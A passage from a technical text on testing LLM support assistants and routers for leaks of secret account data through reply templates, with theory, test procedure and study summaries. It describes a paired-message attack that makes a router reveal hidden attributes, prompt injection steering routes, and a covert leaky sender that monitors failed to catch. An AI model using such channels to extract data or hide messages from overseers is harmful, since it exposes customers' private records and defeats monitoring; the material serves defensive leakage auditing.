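for every reply *y*, every two values *s* and *s′* of the secret, and every *k* that the observer may know beforehand, as long as both values are possible given *k*. In a channel table for a particular *k*, all the rows are then identical, and the observer's probabilities are the same after the reply as before it. The shared text fails this test, because its column contains 0.72 for flagged accounts and 0.53 for the others.

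Ignoring the condition about prior knowledge can hide most of a leak. The 13% figure applied to someone who saw the reply without the question, but the customer who wrote about her parcel knows what she asked. If the router never mistakes the subject of a question, she will receive the billing text only if her request went to fraud review. When she sees that text, the probability of a flag is therefore 82%, the same as with the distinct text. If the router also sends 2% of the remaining parcel questions to billing by mistake, the probability falls to 61%. Using the same text for billing and fraud review protects her from a colleague who glances at her phone, but it hardly hides the flag from her or from a thief using her account.

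*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term noninterference for the absence of such effects. One group of users does not interfere with another through certain commands if the first group's use of those commands has no effect on what the second group can see. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) expresses this as a comparison between a sequence of actions and the same sequence with the first group's actions deleted. The first group does not interfere if the second group would see the same outputs in both cases.

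In the support assistant, the payments team is the first group, setting a flag is the command, and the customer is the second group. Deleting the flag in the parcel case changes the reply, and that one pair of histories is enough to show interference. Showing that there is no interference would require showing that deleting the flag leaves the reply unchanged in every possible history. The original definition also assumes a machine that always produces the same output from the same state and input. If a router's answers vary, their probabilities must match with and without the flag, which again means that the rows must be identical.

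Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out the inference of secret information from information the observer is allowed to have. Suppose the company stops passing the flag to the router and no other part of the application uses it. The payments team then no longer interferes with the customer's replies, but flagged customers may still write about different things than other customers do. If 68% of their questions concern billing, against 48% for everyone else, a colleague who sees only a billing reply can raise their estimate of the probability of a flag from 10% to almost 14%. That is slightly more than they could learn from the shared text when the router used the flag.

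Complete noninterference is often impossible because some outputs have to depend on the secret. Smith gives the example of elections, where the tally must be published even though it reveals something about the individual votes. With six voters, each equally likely to choose either of two candidates, the tally raises the chance of guessing everyone's vote from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64. Similarly, if a company holds back a flagged customer's refund, she will eventually notice that the money hasn't arrived, however carefully the company words its reply.

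## Testing an application for leakage

The worked examples started from known channel tables. For a real application, someone has to measure them by sending matched requests with and without the secret and counting the replies. The owner, or an auditor with the owner's permission, can do this. An outsider usually can't, because the test involves setting the secret and reading the router's log.

### Secret, observer and requests

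The tester starts by naming one secret and one observer. For example, the tester might ask, "Can a customer who asks about a parcel tell whether her account has a risk flag?", because "Does the assistant leak customer data?" is too vague to test. The observer has to be named because a colleague, the customer and someone watching the network each see different evidence. One set of runs can cover all three if the tester records everything and then, for each observer, analyzes only what that observer would have seen.

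Next, the tester sends matched inputs by submitting each message twice, once from an account with the flag and once from an otherwise identical account without it, as researchers have done with Jev. Invented messages are enough to find a leak, but estimating how often real customers would run into it requires a random sample of real messages, with personal details removed.

The tester can set the flag by changing only the flag field, which isolates the flag's effect, or by using the payments team's own tool. The tool may also change other things, such as an account note, so using it is closer to what happens to customers. If the replies differ only when the tester uses the tool, the note probably caused the difference.

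A coin toss should decide which account in each pair gets the flag and which request goes first. Freiling and Schinzel's *Detecting Hidden Storage Side Channel Vulnerabilities in Networked Applications* is the closest precedent for this whole procedure, and it warns that a date looks like fixed text if all the measurements come from one day. A tester who ran the flagged accounts on Monday and the others on Tuesday would wrongly conclude that the date reveals the flag.

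Test runs should go through the whole application, from the chat window to the reply. A staging copy keeps 600 test tickets out of the real queues, but the copy needs the same prompts, thresholds, templates and model version as the live system. For each run, the tester saves the text, links, buttons and emails, records the length and response time, and checks the log for the route the application actually took.

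The logged route helps locate a leak. If flagged accounts go to fraud review more often but the replies look the same, the templates hide the route. If the replies differ even when the routes match, something outside the router depends on the flag, such as a customer profile that fails to load.

### Sorting the replies into templates

Names, dates and ticket numbers make almost every reply unique, so the tester replaces them with markers such as NAME and DATE before comparing replies. Search patterns can find dates and ticket numbers, but names are safer to find by searching for the exact values in the test accounts.

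Masking can also hide a leak. If the NAME marker replaces both empty and filled slots, "Hello ," and "Hello Ana," become the same greeting. If a marker covers the whole ticket number, it hides the revealing FR prefix. The tester should also compare the raw replies and investigate any difference that masking removed.

Freiling and Schinzel automatically removed the parts of a page that change from one request to the next. They requested the same page repeatedly with one value of the secret and kept only the characters common to all the responses. They did the same with the other value and compared the two results. In three web programs, this revealed which user names existed and whether public galleries contained private images.

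The method assumes that a program always treats the same secret the same way. The support assistant sends the fraud review text in reply to only 41% of requests from flagged accounts, so the method would discard the text as noise because it doesn't appear in every reply. When an application uses a router, the tester has to count how often each text appears.

To count texts, the tester needs a rule for when two replies are the same. Exact matching after masking is best for fixed templates because it distinguishes even a curly apostrophe from a straight one. If there is no list of templates, a log parser such as Drain can reconstruct one. Drain sorts lines by word count and opening words, groups similar lines, and replaces words that vary with wildcards. It may therefore treat "within four hours" and "within two hours" as one template, even if the number depends on the flag, so the tester should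 check what each wildcard replaced.

Paraphrased replies are usually grouped using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Grouping replies this way can hide small differences in wording that depend on the secret. Refusals need particular care because Hackett and Garraghan (2026) found in *Behind the Refusal* that signals visible from outside were enough to tell a filter's block from a model's own refusal.

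### Training and checking a guesser

A guesser is a rule or program that takes what the observer sees and outputs the more likely secret. The tester trains it on one part of the runs and scores it on another, so that memorising the training runs doesn't raise its score. Both runs of a pair, and any repeats of the same message, should go in the same part. Testers commonly split the messages in half, train on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves so that every run is used for scoring.

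With only a few templates, the guesser just has to count which value of the secret appeared more often with each text in training. Two older leakage estimators, leakiEst and LeakWatch, rely on counting. *F-BLEAU* says that LeakWatch needs many more runs than the number of secret values multiplied by the number of possible outputs. With two values of the flag and seven different texts, that product is 14, so 600 runs are plenty. Counting fails when every reply is new, because the guesser has no counts for a text that never appeared in training.

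F-BLEAU adds guessers that find the most similar outputs in the training data. On a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, where similar outputs tended to come from the same secret, this reduced the number of examples needed from 35,016 to 333. It didn't help where the outputs had no such pattern, and in one contrived case it needed more examples than counting did. Since no estimator is best for every system, F-BLEAU runs several and uses the one that settles fastest. Its experiments covered simulated data, locations, passports and timing. Embeddings would let a tester do the same with text.

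Apart from sampling error, a guesser's score is a lower limit on what an observer could learn, because a better guesser might do better.

The tester then repeats the training and scoring with shuffled labels, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which run to label as flagged. The guesser should now be right about half the time. If it does clearly better, the scoring is faulty, perhaps because copies of the same run ended up in both the training and scoring data.

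Shuffling the labels does not detect a fault in the runs. If every flagged test account has a name starting with "risk", the guesser will do well with the true labels and drop to chance with the shuffled ones, as it would with a real leak. To catch this, the tester runs a dummy test by preparing two groups of accounts in the usual way, setting no flags, and checking that the guesser can't tell the groups apart.

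### A test with 600 runs

Suppose the tester sends 300 messages from flagged accounts and the same 300 from unflagged ones, and fraud review has its own text.

| Account | Fraud review text | Any other text | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 123 | 177 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 297 | 300 |

The guesser learns to answer "flagged" when a response contains the fraud review text and "not flagged" otherwise. It classifies 123 flagged runs and 297 unflagged runs correctly, for an accuracy of 70% (420 of 600). With shuffled labels, its accuracy would nearly always fall between 46% and 54%, so the responses do leak information about the flag.

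The 82% calculated earlier for the same leak is the probability that a customer who receives the fraud review text has a flagged account, when one account in ten is flagged. The 70% is the share of correct guesses over all runs, when half the accounts are flagged.

| | In the test (50% flagged) | Among real customers (10% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses without seeing the reply | 50% | 90% |
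| Correct guesses after seeing the reply | 70% | 93.2% |
| Flagged accounts among those that receive the fraud review text | 98% | 82% |

The two rates, 41% and 1%, also apply to real customers, but the percentages in the table do not, because they depend on the share of accounts that are flagged. A flagged account is 41 times as likely as an unflagged one to receive the text, so seeing the text multiplies the odds of a flag by 41. In the test, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. Among customers, they rise from 1 to 9 to 41 to 9, a probability of 82%. The tester should therefore report the counts, so that readers can calculate the result for a different share of flagged accounts.

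The 82% figure is uncertain mainly because it depends on only three occurrences in 300 runs for unflagged accounts. The true rate for these accounts could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 2.9%, so the figure could be as low as 61% or as high as 96%. Extra runs without the flag would narrow this range faster than extra runs with it.

### What a null result proves

Sometimes a suspicious text never appears. If it is absent from *n* independent runs, its true rate is below

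1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

with 95% confidence. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, apply this bound to a decoder that made no errors in 8,192 rounds. For 300 runs it comes to 0.99%, so the text could still appear in about 1% of such requests, or 1,000 in every 100,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

If an application sends a certain text only to flagged accounts, and in one of every 1,000 of their requests, a test with 300 flagged runs will miss it 74% of the time. The tester can find such a text in the inventory from the code and then pick messages likely to trigger it, but the rate measured this way will not apply to ordinary traffic.

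A count of zero among the unflagged runs can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the fraud review text look like proof of a flag. If none of the 300 unflagged accounts had received the text, the true rate among unflagged accounts could still have been 1%. At that rate, 18% of the customers who receive the text have no flag.

An application may still leak information even if the measured accuracy is exactly 50%. With 600 runs, the margin of error is about four percentage points each way, so the test could miss a weak leak, and an attacker could learn more from that leak by observing many replies.

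### When a model writes the replies

When an application uses fixed templates, the only thing to test is whether the secret affects which template is chosen. When a model writes each reply, the secret can also affect the reply's length, style and content. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested eight commercial models for these effects.

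Researchers put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the system prompt. The standard instruction called it a secret code and told the model not to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. When asked for the number directly, the models refused all 160 times. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks and trained decoders to guess the secret from the answers.

With the most favourable tasks and decoders, the researchers recovered every two-digit number in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus. The tasks that leaked most were requests for lists of random numbers, which customers rarely send to a support assistant. According to the researchers, a model told to protect 47 avoids writing 47, and its absence reveals the number. The decoders did no better than chance on other numbers in the same prompt, which the model was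 not told to protect.

A smaller experiment used 178 real user prompts and a one-digit secret, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. One decoder counted the digits in the replies. The other three used reply length, 22 measures of style, or embeddings. The researchers also ran these three with every digit removed from the replies, to make sure they weren't simply relying on digits. The table gives the percentage of 80 held-out cases that each decoder got right.

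| Model | Digit counts | Length, digits removed | Style, digits removed | Embeddings, digits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.8 | 71.3 | 32.5 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 57.5 | 36.3 | 12.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3* | 51.3 | 32.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 11.3* | 10.0* |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3* | 26.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

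\* Not significantly above chance.

Length worked on all six models. Embeddings were the best decoder for Opus and Flash-Lite but failed on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a tester who tried nothing else would have wrongly cleared those two. (The two Grok models are missing because xAI had retired them.)

As a control, the researchers retrained all the decoders on shuffled labels. None of the 42 results was significantly above chance, and the highest was 16.3%. This supports the large effects, but with 42 comparisons, a few scores just above the threshold could be luck. It is unclear why ordinary prompts leaked so much here when open-ended tasks in the main experiment revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The shorter secret and the different decoders may explain the difference.

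A leakage test needs the exact prompt that the application uses, because the wording of the instruction can make a large difference. For Opus, a decoder trained under the standard instruction got 64% of digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a short request to keep the number private. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy stayed between 66% and 71% across the instructions tested.

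An application may still leak even if a decoder fails under an unfamiliar prompt. One decoder recovered under 5% of digits from Opus when the number was an account PIN in a memory file. In a separate experiment that also put the number in a memory file, the researchers recovered 23% of two-digit numbers from Opus, compared with 1% by chance.

Their experiment on user memories is the closest to a support assistant with account notes. They gave Opus routine tasks along with varying selections of facts from one user's profile, and trained a classifier to tell from the answer whether a given fact had been in the prompt. It detected 64% of the facts that were there, with false alarms for 32% of those that weren't. A language model that looked for explicit mentions detected 8%, with 2.4% false alarms. At that lower false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14%, so its advantage is smaller when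 false alarms must be rare. From one email about productivity at work, the classifier detected that the profile listed two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned, so a reviewer who only reads replies for leaked facts would miss this leak.

Testing an application for leakage is affordable. Collecting 4,000 answers, enough to train a decoder for two-digit secrets, cost from $1.39 for GPT-5.4 nano to $209 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

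### Why a normal mix of replies proves little

Companies often track the share of replies that use each template and investigate sudden changes. This can reveal a broken router but not a leak. In the earlier example, 5% of requests received the fraud review text, most of them from flagged accounts. If the assistant had picked that 5% at random, the share would have been the same, but the text would have revealed nothing about the flag.

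Pandey and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, a program reads incident reports and sends each to one of 16 routes, with an extra bit in the message. The extra bit is a coin toss in one version of the program and a copy of a private bit from the report in another. Both versions route every incident correctly, and on every route the extra bit is 1 in half the messages.

An auditor who knows exactly how common each message is, and even the correct route for every incident, can't tell the two versions apart. More traffic doesn't help, because the auditor doesn't know which private data is behind each message. An auditor who does know can identify the right version from a single message three times out of four.

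A tester can tell from the mix of messages whether an application leaks, but only in special cases, such as when every request of a given kind gets the same reply. Pandey and colleagues also show that checking each message separately isn't enough. Two replies in a conversation may each look random and yet always agree, so a tester checking longer conversations must compare whole transcripts.

Researchers also built a deliberately leaky sender from a small language model. A decoder read the private bit correctly in all 8,192 test rounds, while monitors that checked the structure and characters of the messages did no better than chance. A monitor given information about how the leak worked did better. The argument about message counts doesn't depend on intent, so it also applies to a support assistant that isn't designed to leak anything.

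In matched runs, the tester sets the risk flag for each run and so knows which setting goes with each reply. The application's owner could also match live replies to risk flags afterwards, but a difference between the replies to flagged and unflagged customers might arise only because the two groups ask about different things.

### Earlier tools for web applications

Researchers built automated leak detectors for web applications long before companies put language models in them. These tools also vary the secret and record what changes, but they examine encrypted network traffic instead of the words on the screen.

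*Sidebuster* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2010) starts from the source code. The developer marks the variables that hold private data, and the tool traces everywhere the data goes, including the conditions that decide which branch the program takes. It then reruns those parts with different values and records the traffic. In a simulated health application with 2,508 medical conditions, seeing the packet sizes reduced an eavesdropper's uncertainty about the user's condition from 11.29 bits to 2.38 bits.

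Sidebuster also repeats its measurements with several users and keeps only the features that stay the same across them. This helps in template tests too, because it filters out quirks of a single test account. Tracing the code is still useful for finding templates that ordinary code selects, but it reveals little about a router. The model reads all its inputs together, so the trace shows only that the flag might affect any route.

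*Automated Black-Box Detection of Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Chapman and Evans, 2011) presents a tool that tests a site without its source code. The tool drives a real browser through the site, repeats each action, and trains a classifier to recognise the action from the traffic. Using the traffic an internet provider could see, it identified the type of doctor a user was looking for on Google Health 88% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. This approach works on any site and includes traffic from third-party scripts, but it explores only the pages reached by following the developer's instructions.

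Chapman and Evans also found that measures of remaining uncertainty were sensitive to unusual samples. For Bing's search suggestions, where their classifier was right 94% of the time, removing the most unusual quarter of the samples lowered the estimate from 0.91 bits to 0.07 bits. They preferred the Fisher criterion, which compares the variation between actions with the variation within each action. Exact matching of templates avoids the problem because two texts are either identical or not.

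*TSA* (Kadron and Bultan, 2022) presents a tool that detects and measures leaks in network traffic. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which one language model proposes possible side channels and another checks them. Even the best models proposed channels that didn't exist, so a tester can use a model to suggest features to compare but still has to measure each one.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of template wording in deployed LLM applications. *Whisper Leak* (2025) comes close, but it infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted packets. How often real assistants leak information through their wording is therefore unknown.

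### How a test can mislead

Repeating prompts makes a test look larger than it is. A router usually gives the same answer to an identical request, so sending ten messages 30 times each gives little more information than sending each once. If four of the ten led to fraud review, the tester would count about 120 occurrences in 300 runs and might estimate the rate at 35% to 46%. With only ten independent messages, the plausible range is 12% to 74%. If the text never appeared, the upper limit on the rate would be 26% instead of 1%.

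Identifiers left in the test data can make an application appear to leak when it doesn't. The names of test accounts may reveal which ones are flagged, the flagged accounts may all be newer, or their ticket numbers may be consecutive because the tester ran them together. A guesser will use any of these clues, so it helps to check which features it relies on as well as running the dummy test.

Differences in input length are harder to judge. Suppose the application adds a 200-word note to the prompt for flagged accounts and nothing for the others. The extra length alone may affect the router and delay the reply. To separate the effect of the note's length from that of its content, the tester can give the unflagged accounts a harmless note of the same length. But if real flagged accounts have longer notes, customers can exploit the difference, so the report should also include the result without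 the harmless note.

Testing the router without its application can overstate or understate a leak. A tester who sends requests straight to the router sees every change of route, including changes between routes that send the same text, but misses the routes that the surrounding code adds and changes outside the text, such as the disappearing refund button.

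## What routes have revealed about users

Two studies from October 2026 measured how much a router's choice reveals about the person who sent a request. In one, a user wrote messages designed to extract hidden data from Jev. In the other, an observer read the routing records of ordinary conversations. Both the user and the observer were given the route itself, so the studies don't directly show what a reply would have revealed.

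### Making the route depend on a hidden attribute

In the parcel case, the route depends on the risk flag, but the customer did nothing to cause that. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a user creates such a dependence on purpose. The user knows the router's question and its options and can write any message, but can't see the account records or change the question. The message links one route to a fact in the records being true and another to that fact being false.

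When a message makes the route depend on a fact in the records, one reply proves little. A request sent to billing may mean that the router found the fact, or that it ignored the condition and picked billing because the message mentions a payment. The user therefore sends a second message with the two routes swapped. The route must change if the router used the fact, but will probably stay the same if it ignored the condition.

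Suppose the first message links "true" to billing and "false" to technical.

| Route after the first message | Route after the reversed message | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Technical | The fact is true |
| Technical | Billing | The fact is false |
| Any other combination | | None |

If both messages go to billing, something other than the fact probably decided the route. If either goes to delivery, the router followed neither branch. The user abstains in both cases, which gives fewer answers but excludes most lucky guesses. The rule can still fail if the router picks billing or technical at random with equal odds, because it would switch routes between the two messages half the time and the user would accept a worthless inference. Repeating the pair of messages would expose this.

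For a fact with more than two possible values, the user tests each value with its own pair of messages and accepts an answer only if exactly one value passes. For a number such as age, the user tests whether it is above or below a threshold.

A user who also sees the router's probabilities can use a looser rule that doesn't require the route to change. The user infers that the fact is true if the probability of billing is higher after the first message than after the reversed one and the probability of technical is lower, however small the differences.

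### Results for Jev and NanoJev

The experiment used a support router with three routes (billing, technical and delivery) and tested four attributes: gender, age group, heart disease and ethnicity. For each attribute, 200 records were created, each containing the attribute and some neutral context. Gender, age group and heart disease each had two values, with 100 records per value. Ethnicity had three values, with 67, 67 and 66 records. Each record took two messages, or six for ethnicity.

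They ran the test on the official Jev and on NanoJev, a separate open-source model that gives the same kinds of answer and is built on a base model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Coverage is the share of records for which the rule produced an inference. Accuracy, shown in the table, is the share of those inferences that were right.

| Model | What the user sees | Gender | Age group | Heart disease | Ethnicity |
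|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Route only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jev | Route and probabilities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NanoJev | Route only | No inferences | No inferences | No inferences | No inferences |
| NanoJev | Route and probabilities | 73.0% | 68.0% | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Coverage was 100% wherever the table gives an accuracy for Jev or NanoJev, except for NanoJev on ethnicity, where it was 80%.

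Jev made no errors in 200 records per attribute, which puts its true error rate on records like these below about 1.5%. NanoJev's results are much weaker. With 200 records, chance can move a score about seven points either way, so 51% for heart disease is no better than a coin toss. The scores for gender and age group are clearly above chance, and the score for ethnicity is modestly above it.

Even 73% is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because the two values were equally common in the test. If one customer in twenty had the attribute, and the error rate were the same for customers with and without it, only about one in eight positive inferences would be right.

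The records were also unusually clean. A real account history contains many facts that might bias a request towards one route and cause more abstentions, and nobody has tested whether Jev's perfect score would hold under those conditions. On the other hand, the researchers used only one message pattern, and a persistent user could try others.

### What hiding the probabilities achieves

Hiding the probabilities completely stopped the attack on NanoJev but made no difference to the attack on Jev, because Jev's routes already contained the answer. Whether hiding them protects private data therefore depends on the model.

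The likely reason is that Jev is more capable. To follow the condition, a router must combine an instruction in the message with the relevant fact in the records. NanoJev does respond to instructions in a message. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, injected text sent 57% to 74% of its support requests to the route an attacker wanted. It may be bad at combining the instruction with a fact from the records. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it's correct, replacing a weak router with a better one could create a leak even if the templates stay the same. It would be prudent to repeat the leakage test whenever the model changes.

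NanoJev's routes revealed nothing about users, but this protection is fragile. Its probabilities still shifted with gender and age group, so the information had reached its output. The shifts were too small to change the route, but a small shift might be enough if a message left two routes almost tied.

Hiding the probabilities can help much more against a passive observer. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 720 pairs of cases from delivery, equipment service and IT support. The two cases in a pair belong to the same category but have different causes. For example, a parcel may be late because it missed a transfer or because of a sorting backlog, and the dispatcher is allowed to know only that it is late. The researchers trained a program to guess which of two causes was the true one, given the correct category and the router's output.

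Hiding the probabilities and any confidence value removed most of the leak across nine typed decision models. The program was right 51% to 58% of the time when given only the category the model chose (52.8% for Jev), compared with 50% by chance. When also given the numbers, it was right 63% to 75% of the time (69.8% for Jev).

These results are compatible with the attack on Jev. In TUPLE-Bench, both causes lead to the same correct category, so the chosen category can reveal the cause only when the model makes a mistake. Consistent with this, the least accurate model, JevK5, chose the right category 84% of the time and leaked the most through its choices, while the most accurate, Clef, was right 98% of the time and leaked the least.

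In the parcel case, by contrast, the risk flag is supposed to change the route, so a more accurate router reveals more. The low TUPLE-Bench figures are therefore reassuring only about details that should never affect the route, and only when the observer doesn't write the requests. The cases are also synthetic, and the program received the two possible causes in advance, whereas a real observer might not know them.

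Yang and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep the cause secret. They gave the models 16 causes and a "withhold" option, with instructions to choose "withhold" if the recipient wasn't allowed to know the cause. Jev still named a cause in 38% of its responses, almost always the right one. OpenJev, an open-source alternative, never withheld and named the right cause 97% of the time. If an application had a separate template for each option, the customer would learn the cause from the reply. Even when models chose "withhold", the probabilities usually revealed the cause, since the most probable of the 16 causes was the right one at least 87% of the time.

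### From route labels to templates

Wang and colleagues read the chosen routes directly from the model's output, and their experiment involved no reply text. But a user could get the same information from reply text if each route had its own template. If the billing text always follows the billing route and never another, it identifies the route as reliably as the label does, and the results for Jev also apply.

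If the support assistant's router treated the risk flag as Jev treated the four attributes, two messages would be enough to tell whether an account was flagged. That would be a much larger leak than the one calculated earlier, in which most requests from flagged accounts still got an ordinary reply. The researchers did not test a risk flag, so this is an extrapolation, but the leak would work through the same mechanism.

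Giving two routes the same text offers little protection, because the user needs only one pair of routes with different texts. The four-route assistant has six such pairs, and giving billing and fraud review the same text still leaves five.

Other features of an application might make this harder. If crafted messages often triggered the support assistant's rule for handing uncertain requests to a person, the user would have to abstain more often. The paper doesn't report how high Jev's probabilities were in these tests, so we can't tell how often that would happen. An employee who reads the resulting tickets may also notice two strange messages from the same account, a check that is missing when an assistant answers and closes requests automatically.

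The attack can reach only data that the router receives. It can expose a risk flag in the records, but not a refund limit that exists only in the application's code. Wang and colleagues suggest giving Jev fewer sensitive fields, among other measures, but have not tested how well this works.

### Whose data is at risk

A customer who uses this attack to find out her age, her gender or whether she has heart disease learns nothing new. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would harm anyone. An attacker could do harm only if they could send messages from an account without already knowing what its records contain.

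The clearest case is the company's own judgements about a customer, which it has chosen not to show her. She doesn't normally know that she has a risk flag, what a support agent wrote about her last call, or how likely the company thinks she is to cancel. She may have good reasons to want this information, but a fraudster with an account could use the same method to check whether the company suspects them yet.

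The account's owner can also be the victim. A thief who has taken over the account, or a former partner who still has the password, can read whatever the account page displays. But the records the application adds to each message may contain more, such as a note that the customer asked for large print because of an eye disease. Two messages could be enough to confirm a suspicion about such a fact.

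The records could also describe someone other than the user. On a marketplace, the state for a buyer's complaint might include the seller's dispute history. In a company account, it might include notes about a colleague. The published tests covered only the user's own attributes, but the method does not depend on whose attributes they are. For each field the router receives, a reviewer should ask who can send a message that includes it and whether that person already knows its value.

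*InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that know a user's personal details and write routine messages to other people. Across five models, recipients inferred private attributes 16.8 percentage points more often, on average, than the messages stated them. When the researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol to protect privacy, it stopped stating the attributes, but recipients could still infer 21% to 25% of them. These messages were freely written and contained many possible clues, so the percentages don't apply to fixed templates.

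### Reading topics from routing records

Chen studied a more common situation, in which nobody writes special messages. Many companies send their requests to language models through a gateway, a service that tracks use and cost. Some gateways include a router that sends each request to either an expensive, strong model or a cheap, weak one. The gateway may record the time, the caller, the chosen model and the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), even when the company has turned off message logging.

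In at least six of the eleven systems that Chen surveyed, the records can link a caller to the model without storing any message text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. An administrator could therefore try to infer from employees' routes which of them often ask about their health.

Chen ran about 1.7 million real requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, through open-source routers. He set the cut-off so that half of the non-sensitive requests reached the strong model, then checked how often sensitive requests did.

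A simple comparison would be misleading because sensitive messages may be shorter or longer than others, and length can affect the route. The observer usually has the token counts anyway, so the question is what the route adds. Chen therefore compares requests of similar length. He sorts the messages in a sensitive category into ten equal groups by length and finds how often non-sensitive messages of each length reach the strong model. He then calculates

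gap = P(strong | category) − Σ*k* *w*ₖ × P(strong | non-sensitive, length group *k*)

where *w*ₖ is the share of the category's messages in group *k*. The sum is the rate at which the category would reach the strong model if only length mattered.

Suppose there are two length groups instead of ten, equally common among non-sensitive messages, and that 30% of the short messages and 70% of the long ones reach the strong model, for an overall rate of 50%. In a sensitive category, 80% of messages are short, and 20% of all the category's messages reach the strong model. The simple difference is 30 points. But non-sensitive messages with the same mix of lengths would reach the strong model 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of the time, so the length-matched gap is 18 points and the other 12 points reflect length alone.

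The table gives the length-matched gaps for two routers, in percentage points. A negative number means requests in that category reached the strong model less often than similar non-sensitive requests. The middle column excludes repeated prompts. For harassment and self-harm, it covers only prompts absent from the data Chen had explored earlier, and for medical requests it counts each prompt once.

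| Category | RouteLLM, all requests | RouteLLM, repeats removed | notdiamond-0001, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −19 | −28 |
| Self-harm | −24 | −19 | −10 |
| Medical | −33 | −31 | −15 |

In the data reserved for confirming the result, 61% of the harassment requests repeated a prompt from the exploratory data. For notdiamond-0001, removing the repeats reduced the self-harm gap to three points, which could be chance.

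RouteLLM sent sexual requests to the strong model 10 percentage points more often than comparable requests, and violent requests 7 points more often, while notdiamond-0001 sent both 5 points less often. Use of the weak model is therefore not a general sign of a sensitive request, and an observer has to know how the particular router treats each subject.

The medical figures are less certain than the others. The harassment and self-harm labels came with the data, from an automated moderation system, and Chen did not check them. He used language models to label medical requests and required 85% of the messages they labelled medical to be medical. The actual shares were 75% on LMSYS-Chat, where he checked the labels himself, and 70% on WildChat, where an AI assistant checked them. He therefore treats all the medical results as exploratory. When he simulated labelling errors for the LMSYS-Chat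 data, the direction of the gap stayed the same but its size ranged from 10 to 23 points.

### From one request to a person

An observer can infer little about a single request from a gap of 19 or 31 points. Chen measures an observer's success with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the observer's score ranks a randomly chosen person from the target group above a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

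For one route, the AUC is ½ + ½ × *d*, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' rates of reaching the strong model. For medical requests routed by RouteLLM, *d* is 0.31, so the AUC is about 0.65. The route can add little to what token counts already reveal. For harassment, token counts alone gave an AUC of about 0.78, and adding the route raised it by only 0.01. The gain was 0.05 for self-harm and 0.11 for medical requests.

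Chen then tested whether an observer could recognise people who often ask medical questions. He could run this test only on WildChat, because it has a user identifier based on a scrambled internet address. He compared users whose requests were at least 20% medical with users who had made no medical requests. Leaving out everyone in between made the task easier. The observer counted how many of a user's first 20 requests had gone to the strong model.

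The AUC for RouteLLM was 0.71, compared with 0.54 for message length alone. Chen had set a target of 0.75 before running the test, so by his own standard it failed. An earlier version with less reliable labels had barely reached the target, at 0.7515, but Chen now attributes that result to noise. The AUC for notdiamond-0001 was 0.66.

A domain router, which sorts requests by subject instead of choosing between a strong and a weak model, revealed much more. An observer who could see whether it had labelled each request as health achieved an AUC of 0.92. This figure is probably too high because the same labels had helped decide which messages the judges would read. The health label was also unreliable for some other subjects. In LMSYS-Chat, the router applied it to 27% of opening messages flagged as sexual and 24% of those flagged as harassment, but only 3% of those neither flagged nor medical.

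Suppose 6% of users are frequent medical askers, about the same share as in the test, and the observer's scores follow bell curves of equal width for them and for other users. With an AUC of 0.71, an observer who wrongly flags one in ten of the other users would find about 30% of the frequent medical askers, and only one in six of the people flagged would be frequent medical askers. With an AUC of 0.92 and the same false alarm rate, the observer would find about three quarters of them, and nearly one in three of the people flagged would be frequent medical askers. Neither list would prove anything about an individual, but an employer might still act on it.

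More requests improved the AUC for RouteLLM less than one might expect. It was 0.74 with 50 requests, whereas Chen's simulation predicts 0.90 if users differ only in how often they ask about medical subjects. Real users also differ in how often their other requests reach the strong model, which adds noise, much as habitual billing questions do for the risk flag.

The AUC of 0.71 came from the number of strong-model requests alone, which an observer might find on an itemised bill. In a second comparison on a slightly different group of users, the complete sequence of routes raised the AUC by only 0.02.

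### Why routes follow the topic

Many routers that choose between a strong and a weak model seem to rely heavily on a request's topic, although they are meant to assess its difficulty. If they used difficulty alone, their choices would reveal the topic only to the extent that some topics are harder than others.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested this with tasks that a weak model can do as well as a strong one, such as subtracting two numbers or sorting a short list. One of RouteLLM's routers sent every simple arithmetic and programming question to GPT-4o, the strong model, but only 4% of the harmful requests. Another, of the type Chen used, sent 98% of the arithmetic questions and 8% of the harmful requests to GPT-4o.

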